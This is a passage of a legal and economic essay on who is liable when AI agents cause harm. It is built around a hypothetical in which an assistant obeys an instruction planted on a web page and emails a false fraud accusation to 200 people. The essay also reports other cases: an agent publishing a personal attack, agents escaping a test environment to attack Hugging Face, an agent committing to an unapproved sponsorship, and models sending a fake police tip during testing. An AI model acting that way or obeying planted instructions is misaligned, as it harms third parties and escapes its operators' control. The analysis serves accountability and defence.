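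O might then argue that C was partly at fault. A court can reduce her compensation if she carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the loss. It would be harder to blame her for choosing an "Always Allow" setting, since O offered it and foreseeable use includes predictable lapses of attention. O can't rely on a clause in its terms of service capping its liability at the subscription price, because the directive bars any contract term or national law that limits what an injured person can recover.

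O can still update the assistant after the sale, so it remains responsible for defects in its software that appear later and for failing to supply security updates. A toaster manufacturer, by contrast, might avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale. C has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

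C could also sue M, and O and M would be jointly and severally liable if M's model was a defective component. But a component manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by the larger product's manufacturer, and M would argue that O connected the model to a tool that deletes files. T's search tool probably provided the safety that people expect from a search tool, because it found a relevant page and returned it accurately.

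C would be in a much worse position if a malicious tool she had installed herself had deleted the photographs. Its anonymous author would be hard to find, and O could say that the tool was never within its control. The directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up funds for victims who can't get compensation from anyone else.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and a consumer generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. C's claim therefore depends on German legislation. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed this legislation on 8 October 2026 and that it was published on 27 October. It applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), and the courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

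Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the rules. Twelve member states had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no visible progress. Germany, then among the twelve, has since adopted the rules, bringing the total to at least four of 27. Austria published its draft in October, but parliament had received no government bill by 4 December. In a country that is late, someone in C's position may have to argue under the old law, where it is less certain that software is a product.

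The rules will differ even among countries that adopt them on time. The directive lets countries deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Finland will continue to do so. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts make it easier to qualify for the presumption in complex cases, which the directive doesn't clearly permit.

The directive's original text applied the new rules to products that first went on sale after 9 December and the old rules to those that went on sale before 9 December, so neither set covered a product that first went on sale on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by applying the new rules to products that first went on sale after 8 December.

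Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may also bring an older product under the new rules. Suppose O had sold C an assistant in 2025 that could only read her files, then sent an update in 2027 that let it delete them. If O had not considered deletion in its original risk assessment, the update would probably be a substantial modification, because it changes what the product does and creates a new danger. A routine security fix would not count as one.

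### The AI Act and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

The AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, governs how companies build and supply AI systems but doesn't give victims a claim for damages. Its Article 25 divides duties along the supply chain of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

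Article 25 also requires the provider and its suppliers of tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Such agreements would partly address the problem that T and M know little about what O does with their products.

It wouldn't apply to O, because researching suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If a customer started using the assistant to rank job applicants, the customer could become a provider. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. M already has a separate duty, regardless of risk. Since August 2025,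 developers of new general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on those models documentation of their capabilities and limits.

S might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as consumers. If a claimant proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. For an ordinary system like O's, the presumption would have applied only if the causal link was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

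The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the text later that year. The withdrawal hurts S's case, but only to a limited extent. The presumption would have helped S show that O's missing approval step led to the emails, but that link is fairly obvious anyway. S would still have had to prove the harder part of its case, that O owed it a duty to protect it from the kind of loss it suffered.

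### California's AB 316 and Air Canada's chatbot

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses a much narrower problem. Under the State of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". M developed the model, O used it to build the assistant, and the buyer used the assistant, so the rule could apply to all three.

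AB 316 leaves every other defence in place. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarizes the final provision as also allowing evidence about the comparative fault of other people and companies. Amendments of 2 September 2025 made these exceptions clearer, according to California Legislature (2025). Section 230 is a federal defence, so a state law could not have removed it.

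O could not argue that the assistant decided by itself to email 200 people. It could still argue that the page's author planted the order, that M supplied a model that was too easy to trick, or that nobody could have foreseen the emails. The last argument comes close to the forbidden one, because unforeseeable behaviour is much of what people mean when they call an AI autonomous. Courts will have to prevent defendants from using it to bring back the autonomy defence. The published research on planted instructions would make that fairly easy in S's case.

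Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts more accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 doesn't create a new claim or presume fault, so S would still have to prove an ordinary tort.

AB 316 also has no rule for how several companies should share a loss. Existing California law partly covers this. Defendants in a negligence case are generally jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as a lost contract, while a 1986 ballot measure limits each one to its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain, in injury cases. If O and M were both negligent, S could probably collect the whole 100,000 euros from either. AB 316 only stops either company from assigning part of the blame to the software.

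Air Canada tried something very similar in a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), without success. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada refused the refund.

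Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

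The decision doesn't bind other courts, and its facts were easier than S's because Air Canada, like the clinic in Hamm, already knew the right answer. Moffatt also sued for negligent misrepresentation, which protects people who rely on a careless statement. The 200 recipients relied on the email about S, but S itself didn't. *Moffatt* supports the view that O is responsible for what its assistant writes, but S would need a different tort, such as defamation, to recover its loss.

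The tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost. A deployer in Air Canada's position would have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover any of it.

### What suppliers' contracts can change

Model developers usually write their terms so that most of the risk stays with the customer. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, limited the company's liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims about their own applications. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 also capped liability based on 12 months' fees and included a promise about intellectual property. Neither company's promise would have covered a claim over a false accusation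 of fraud.

Developers accept even less responsibility for third-party tools. In its December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI disclaimed responsibility for other companies' services and their output, and capped its own liability at 100 dollars or 12 months' payments, whichever was larger. Free tools, including those in public directories, rarely come with any promise. GitHub, for example, publishes its MCP server under the MIT licence, which supplies software "as is" and rejects liability for any damages.

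Such terms could leave O bearing most of the loss. Suppose S wins 100,000 euros from O, and a court finds M's model 30 percent responsible. Without a contract, O might recover 30,000 euros from M. If the contract had the usual cap, set at the past year's fees, and O had paid M 5,000 euros in that year, O would recover at most 5,000 euros and bear at least 95,000 itself. If S sued M instead and won, M could demand reimbursement from O under an indemnity for claims about O's application.

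One reason for this arrangement is that M sells the same model to thousands of companies for small fees and can't inspect what each of them connects to it. Another is that O decides whether the assistant can send mail, so O should have a strong incentive to be careful. But with a cap of 5,000 euros, M loses little from O's claims when its model is unusually easy to trick. O could ask for a higher cap, though a small customer has little chance of getting one.

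None of these terms bind S, because O and M can't agree between themselves to take away someone else's claim. S never accepted the cap and received nothing in return for it. C accepted O's terms when she bought the assistant, but a cap in those terms would still not defeat her product liability claim.

The directive does let suppliers limit some claims against each other by contract. A manufacturer that pays a victim can normally recover a share from the supplier of the defective component. If the supplier was a small software company when it put the component on the market, the manufacturer can agree in advance to give up that right. The rule is meant to ensure that fear of a ruinous claim doesn't keep small companies out of the software business. C would lose nothing by such an agreement, because O would still owe her the full amount.

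Contracts matter least when the company that accepted the risk can't pay. If O is a start-up with no assets and no insurance covering the claim, its promise to indemnify M is worthless, and so is S's judgment against O. S would then have to seek compensation from M or T. No contract between the companies would prevent this, but S would still have to show that M or T owed it a duty of care despite never having dealt with it.

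## Proposed duties of care for tool providers, orchestrators and model developers

If O can't pay, S has to seek compensation from M or T, and existing law gives it no reliable claim against either. Scholars, companies and legislators have proposed various duties of care. Some proposals would place these duties on the business that runs the agent, others on the company that built the orchestrating software or the model, and a few would divide them among everyone. Nearly all would require little of tool providers.

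### The business that runs the agent

Schneier would hold whoever deploys the agent responsible. The law would treat the software as the deployer's representative, much as it treats a human employee. A company is liable for errors in summaries its writers produce, and it must honour contracts its representatives sign in its name. If software were exempt, companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with programs even when the programs made more mistakes.

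This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on any theory of what an AI is. It would also give S a defendant it can find, since the email came from O. Schneier applies the same reasoning to the shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI plan to build, which nobody will trust unless someone takes responsibility for unwanted purchases. To show the scale of the problem, he multiplies Google's five trillion searches a year by an error rate of 10 percent and gets 16,000 false summaries per second. That figure is too high because not every search produces an AI summary, but even a hundredth of it would leave victims to deal with a lot of errors. He accepts that liability could end many current uses of agents.

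The rule is harder on deployers that are not software companies. If the buyer were a furniture maker with 12 employees that had installed an assistant itself and connected it to the company mailbox, the furniture maker would be the deployer. It would be fair to hold the company responsible for letting the assistant send mail, but it could not retrain M's model or find out how easy the model was to trick. If M's contract also capped what the furniture maker could recover, M would have little reason to improve the model.

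Burgess reaches a similar result through Promise Theory, a method for analysing systems made of independent parts. It starts from the principle that no part can promise anything on behalf of another. Burgess concludes that the receiver is responsible for what it accepts, just as the person catching a ball decides whether to catch it. If one provider seems unreliable, the receiver can also consult another. O's assistant could have looked for a second source before it repeated an accusation of fraud. That would have taken little effort and would probably have found no support for the claim.

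But the 200 recipients were further along the chain than O. They accepted the email, and one of them dropped S without checking it. Taken literally, the principle would make that customer responsible for S's loss. Burgess avoids this by requiring the agent's side to remedy any harm to third parties, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the principle. His approach works better for a dispute between O and T, who chose to deal with each other, than for S, which accepted nothing from anyone. He also concedes that investigating a complicated failure will more often lead to a compromise than to a single culprit.

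### The developer of the orchestrating agent

Srinivasan suggests three ways legislators could divide liability when agents from different companies work together: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible.

The presumption would help most when records are missing, for example when nobody can tell whether O's assistant or company R's research agent dropped the word "anonymous". O would then be primarily responsible unless it proved that R's agent was at fault. O would therefore have good reason to keep R's reports and to avoid agents that don't supply usable ones.

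Srinivasan doesn't specify what O would have to prove to rebut the presumption. If O needed R's internal records, R could prevent the rebuttal by not keeping any. A fairer rule would let O rebut the presumption by producing the report as it arrived, since O can always save a copy.

She also names the *developer* of the orchestrating agent, who may not be the one running it. If the furniture maker ran its own copy of OpenClaw, the presumption would fall on an open-source project that had sold nothing and set no permissions. A presumption against whoever runs the orchestrator would avoid this. The difference doesn't matter to S, because O both built and runs its assistant. The presumption would add little in S's original case anyway, because nobody disputes that O's assistant sent the emails, and S would still have to show that O owed S a duty.

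### Dividing one incident into stages

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would not assign a whole incident to one party. A court would find the harmful step in the agent's log and ask four questions about it:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
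4. Did the agent do something irreversible, legally consequential or harmful to outsiders without asking for confirmation?

When an agent pursues the user's goal by a means the user never approved, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and chooses the result but not the method. Responsibility would then pass to the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, a way of getting him into Davos that he had never approved.

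Yao compares an agent that instead pursues a new goal to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, which the law calls a *frolic*. The employer is not vicariously liable for a frolic, so the user would owe nothing. The developer would be strictly liable for a product that could change its goal without checking with anyone.

Another of Yao's cases is closer to S's. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on the maintainer after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had given it few instructions, had let it find bugs, propose fixes, respond on GitHub and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao divides the incident into delegation, writing and publication. The delegation was lawful. The agent went beyond its instructions when it wrote the attack, and it could publish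 the attack only because its design did not require prior approval. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly granted and whether they had ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer could be primarily liable for a system that publishes damaging claims without review.

In S's case, searching the web was clearly a means to the buyer's goal. Warning 200 people doesn't help anyone decide whether to place an order, so the email seems to serve a new goal that the page's author planted. On that view, the buyer owes nothing and the assistant's developer is strictly liable. But O could argue that warning a buyer's contacts about fraud is part of a purchasing assistant's job, and that the assistant only went too far. Whether O had given the assistant too much freedom would then be the issue, which is closer to a negligence question. Specialists disagree a lot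 about which steps in a log contributed to a failure, so they would probably disagree about this too.

The framework also gives little guidance on dividing responsibility among O, M and T. It mentions tool providers and deployers as possible defendants, but its comparisons are mainly between a user and a developer. Those comparisons are also incomplete, because an employee on a private errand and a careless contractor are still personally liable, while software has no money to pay damages. Yao therefore puts the developer in the software's place, which may be good policy but isn't justified by the comparison with employees.

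Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is more useful because it requires features that a judge can check without understanding the model. An agent would have to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check periodically that it is still working toward the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some commands or network requests. Those checks address technical risks, but O's assistant needed a similar check before it accused a company of fraud. A user who knowingly switched to an autonomous mode might bear more of the fault, but Yao would not treat permission to "send replies autonomously" as permission to send defamatory claims. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested how well the standard works in practice.

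### Sharing the work

Model developers prefer to describe responsibility as shared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, assigns tasks to developers, deployers and users in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Developers should anticipate how customers will use their models and work on defences against planted instructions. Deployers should isolate agents, restrict their permissions, monitor them and keep logs where appropriate. Users should decide carefully what to entrust to an agent.

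This division makes sense because each party controls something the others don't. A design called CaMeL converts the user's request into code in a restricted programming language, and a separate program runs the code and tracks where every piece of data came from. If O adopted this design with a rule that text from a web page may never determine an email's recipients, the planted instruction would fail, however well written. M could not add such a rule to O's system from outside. The rule would not stop the false accusation from going out if the buyer asked the assistant to send its findings to colleagues.

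When several parties share responsibility but it isn't clear how much each one bears, they can easily blame one another. The brief is security guidance, so it doesn't set shares. It defines tool providers but gives them no specific task in its list, which is odd because it also warns that a compromised tool can run malicious code and plant instructions. It leaves most of the reliable controls to deployers, which suits an organisation of model developers, although deployers do set the permissions.

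Governments have started to publish similar guidance. In January 2026, Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan describes as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It is voluntary and asks organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and to decide where a person must approve its actions. Neither document gives S a claim, but S could cite both, along with the MCP recommendations, as evidence that O was careless.

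### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, S would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Yao discusses law professor David Vladeck's view that strict liability may be the only stable rule for machines that no longer fit the law of principals and agents. Yao prefers to keep fault-based liability where logs are available but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where evidence is missing.

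A developer that pays for all the harm its model causes has a reason to look for improvements that no court would think to require. It can also spread the cost over thousands of customers. But M did not connect its model to a mailbox. If M were liable for everything its customers' agents did, it might forbid the riskier uses or raise its prices for everyone, including businesses that check every email. O would also have less reason to be careful, unless M could make O repay it.

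In the United States, strict liability for false statements would also conflict with the constitutional requirement of fault in most defamation cases. Strict liability for sending mass email without approval would be easier to defend.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort liability, the "stick", with two alternatives. The "carrot" is immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. Immunity would give companies certainty, but S would lose its claim because of an audit it had no part in. The "net" is a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. S could receive its 100,000 euros quickly, without knowing whether O or R had dropped a word. But careful and careless companies may pay the same contribution, so the fund would need to charge more to companies whose agents cause more harm.

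### What US officials and Congress propose

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made liability an urgent issue in Washington. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had carried out the attack after escaping a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation in which the AI evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had carried out the attack.

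The administration's answer is to rely on existing law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports remarks on 25 September by Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Ferguson wants to see whether product liability and consumer protection law are insufficient before considering anything new. He also rejected language that makes agents sound like people. When someone gives a tool an instruction and the tool follows it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (By "tool" he meant the AI itself.)

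That remark applies well to a company whose agent follows the company's instructions. It applies less well to S, because the instruction to warn people came from a stranger's web page, not from O or the buyer. Ferguson's comparison doesn't settle whether O should be held responsible for that.

The administration's officials seem to have different companies in mind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He seems to mean model developers, while Ferguson's remark points to the company that uses the model. In 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought the agency should not punish a developer over how other people might misuse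 a general-purpose tool, and under his leadership the FTC later cancelled the order.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". A remark at a public event is not binding, so Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in concluding that this one creates a de facto federal standard for detailed logs, but a company under investigation would be unwise to ignore it. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC had an industry-wide inquiry under way. The inquiry concerns dangers to consumers, and S could not sue under the FTC Act itself.

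On 9 October, a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but its warning gave victims no new right to compensation. Anthropic had disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing, a mistake similar to what happened to S.

Some members of Congress want to go further. The proposals differ in how much they would help S.

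The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compares a harmful AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous defect at the time of deployment.

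According to National Law Review, the *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover AI components inside larger systems and rule out possible Section 230 defences. It would therefore probably cover M's model. Its section headings refer to developer and deployer liability for harm to a "business or consumer", so S might have a claim, unlike under the EU directive, if a lost contract counts as harm.

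Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the AI LEAD Act because consumers currently have no clear route to compensation and the bill would give developers a reason to design safer products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that it would set back American AI and the economy. Part of the bill only requires developers to take reasonable care, as negligence law often does already, so that part is less radical than the criticism suggests. Treating all AI as a product would be a bigger change, because courts still disagree about whether software is one.

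Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which she released in October 2026, is stricter. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) notes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft is also meant to help third parties sue developers. S is such a third party, so the draft could give S a claim against M. It would also make M pay for O's choice to allow mass email, unless M could recover part of the money from O.

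Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed a separate AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts without instructions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law".

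Under the bill, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The bill is thus easier on an operator like O than on a developer like M, since a careless operator could say that it didn't know. The bill wouldn't apply to S's case, because nobody broke into a computer.

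Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a discussion draft, is meant to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. Large platforms would have to admit trusted agents that act for their users. In return, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty and would appear in an FTC registry, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) thinks independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative designs.

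FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists further duties in the draft. An agent's provider would have to act as a prudent person would, keep records that the user can review, and get the user's specific consent before handing authority to another agent. No contract could waive the provider's basic duties to the user. The consent rule would have stopped O's assistant from giving R's agent authority to act for the buyer without the buyer's knowledge. But the provider would owe these duties to the buyer, not to S, so it could meet them even if its assistant ruined a third party's reputation.

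Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI reported the attack. None of these proposals will be easy to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

### How much care is enough?

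Most of these proposals leave open how much a company should spend on precautions. Lawyers and economists often start from a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, meaning the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. Judges seldom do the arithmetic, but the test helps to show why several companies may each have a duty to take precautions.

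Companies won't take every worthwhile precaution voluntarily. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that operate inside their users' online accounts. In the model, an agent's provider invests too little in safety when platforms or third parties bear some of the harm. O has the same problem, because it would pay for a confirmation step while much of the benefit would go to suppliers such as S.

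Suppose that O's assistant causes ten incidents like S's every year, at 100,000 euros each. The expected loss is 1,000,000 euros a year. The following figures are also invented:

- T can filter planted orders and doubtful accusations out of its results for 150,000 euros a year, which stops 40 percent of the incidents.
- O can require a person to confirm mass emails for 200,000 euros a year, which stops 80 percent.
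- M can train its model to be more cautious, which stops 50 percent. O's users bear 40,000 euros a year of the cost through M's prices.

If the effects are independent, each precaution stops a fixed percentage of the incidents that the others miss. O's step reduces the ten incidents to two, and M's training reduces those two to one. The remaining loss is 100,000 euros and the two precautions cost 240,000 euros, for a total of 340,000 euros.

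| Precautions taken by | Cost of precautions | Incidents left | Remaining loss | Total | Total if T's filter costs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| T | 150,000 | 6 | 600,000 | 750,000 | 603,000 |
| M | 40,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| O | 200,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| T and M | 190,000 | 3 | 300,000 | 490,000 | 343,000 |
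| T and O | 350,000 | 1.2 | 120,000 | 470,000 | 323,000 |
| O and M | 240,000 | 1 | 100,000 | **340,000** | 340,000 |
| T, O and M | 390,000 | 0.6 | 60,000 | 450,000 | **303,000** |

Each precaution looks worthwhile by itself. T's filter would cost 150,000 euros and prevent losses of 400,000, so a court that considered T alone might call it careless for not having one. But if O and M have already taken their precautions, only one incident a year remains, and the filter would prevent losses of just 40,000 euros, less than it costs.

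If O does nothing and M trains its model, five incidents remain. The filter would then prevent two of them, worth 200,000 euros, and pay for itself. So T's duty to provide a filter depends on whether O has a confirmation step, which T can't see. One solution is to let T assume that the companies using its search tool take reasonable care, unless T has reason to think otherwise.

The result changes if T can use the same filter for 50 customers like O. Each customer's share of the cost is then 150,000 / 50 = 3,000 euros. Even after O and M have taken precautions, the filter is worth having because it prevents losses of 40,000 euros per customer. The cheapest option is now for all three to take precautions, at 3,000 + 200,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 = 303,000 euros. A rule that made only O responsible might not lead to this outcome unless O and the other customers could pay T to build the filter.

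The choice between negligence and strict liability affects who bears the remaining loss. Even if O and M take the precautions they owe, one supplier a year still loses 100,000 euros. Under negligence, the supplier bears that loss because nobody was careless, while under strict liability O or M pays it. The total cost is 340,000 euros either way, unless having to pay leads the companies to find better precautions or drop the mass email feature.

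### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody knows how many incidents O's assistant will cause, and a small change in that number can reverse the result. With M's training in place, O's step is worth its cost only if the assistant would cause more than five incidents a year without any precautions. Published tests of planted instructions don't measure this rate.

The 80 percent for O's step is just as uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through confirmation requests without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". If the step stopped only 30 percent of incidents, O's and M's precautions together would cost 590,000 euros, including the remaining losses, compared with 540,000 for M's training alone. O could help people pay attention by asking for confirmation only when an email goes to many people or accuses someone of a crime.

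The effects may not be independent either. Suppose that M's training only stops obvious planted orders, which a person at O would have noticed anyway. The two precautions together would still stop only 80 percent of the incidents, and the total would be 440,000 euros, 40,000 more than with O's step alone. Precautions that address different problems are more valuable together. For example, M could concentrate on planted orders while O's reviewers looked for accusations without a reliable source.

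Filters can also do harm by removing true information. Once O and M have acted, adding T's shared filter saves O's users and their suppliers 37,000 euros a year. But if the filter also hid one genuine fraud warning every two years, and each hidden warning cost a buyer 100,000 euros, the expected harm would be 50,000 euros a year, more than the filter saves. A confirmation step is better in this respect because it only delays a true warning and lets a person decide.

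Small companies pose another problem, because many precautions cost about the same regardless of how many people they protect. If O had a tenth of the customers and caused one incident a year, it could not justify spending 200,000 euros to prevent losses of at most 80,000. A strict application of the test would excuse that omission, and the supplier O harmed would receive nothing for it. But O could still limit its assistant to writing to ten people at once, at very little cost. A court should look for such cheap precautions before excusing a small company.

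If T were a volunteer offering a free search tool, the filter could still save 50 customers far more than it cost. But the volunteer would have to pay 150,000 euros a year and would get none of the savings. Faced with a legal duty, the volunteer would probably withdraw the tool. A better rule would place the duty on businesses that build the tool into paid products, or on a directory that can screen many tools at once.

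The test also assumes that a careless company can pay damages. If O has only 50,000 euros, that is the most it can lose in a lawsuit, so liability gives it no reason to spend 200,000 on a confirmation step. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. With M's training in place, an insurer would expect to pay 500,000 euros a year in claims if O had no confirmation step and 100,000 if it had one. The insurer could therefore offer O a discount larger than the cost of the step. Yao similarly suggests lower premiums for companies whose agents meet the Reasonable Agent standard.

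This would work only if the insurer checked that people at O actually read what they approve. If O were uninsured and insolvent, S could collect from M under joint and several liability only if M was also at fault. If M had been careful, S would bear the loss from O's carelessness unless legislators had made M strictly liable or set up a compensation fund.
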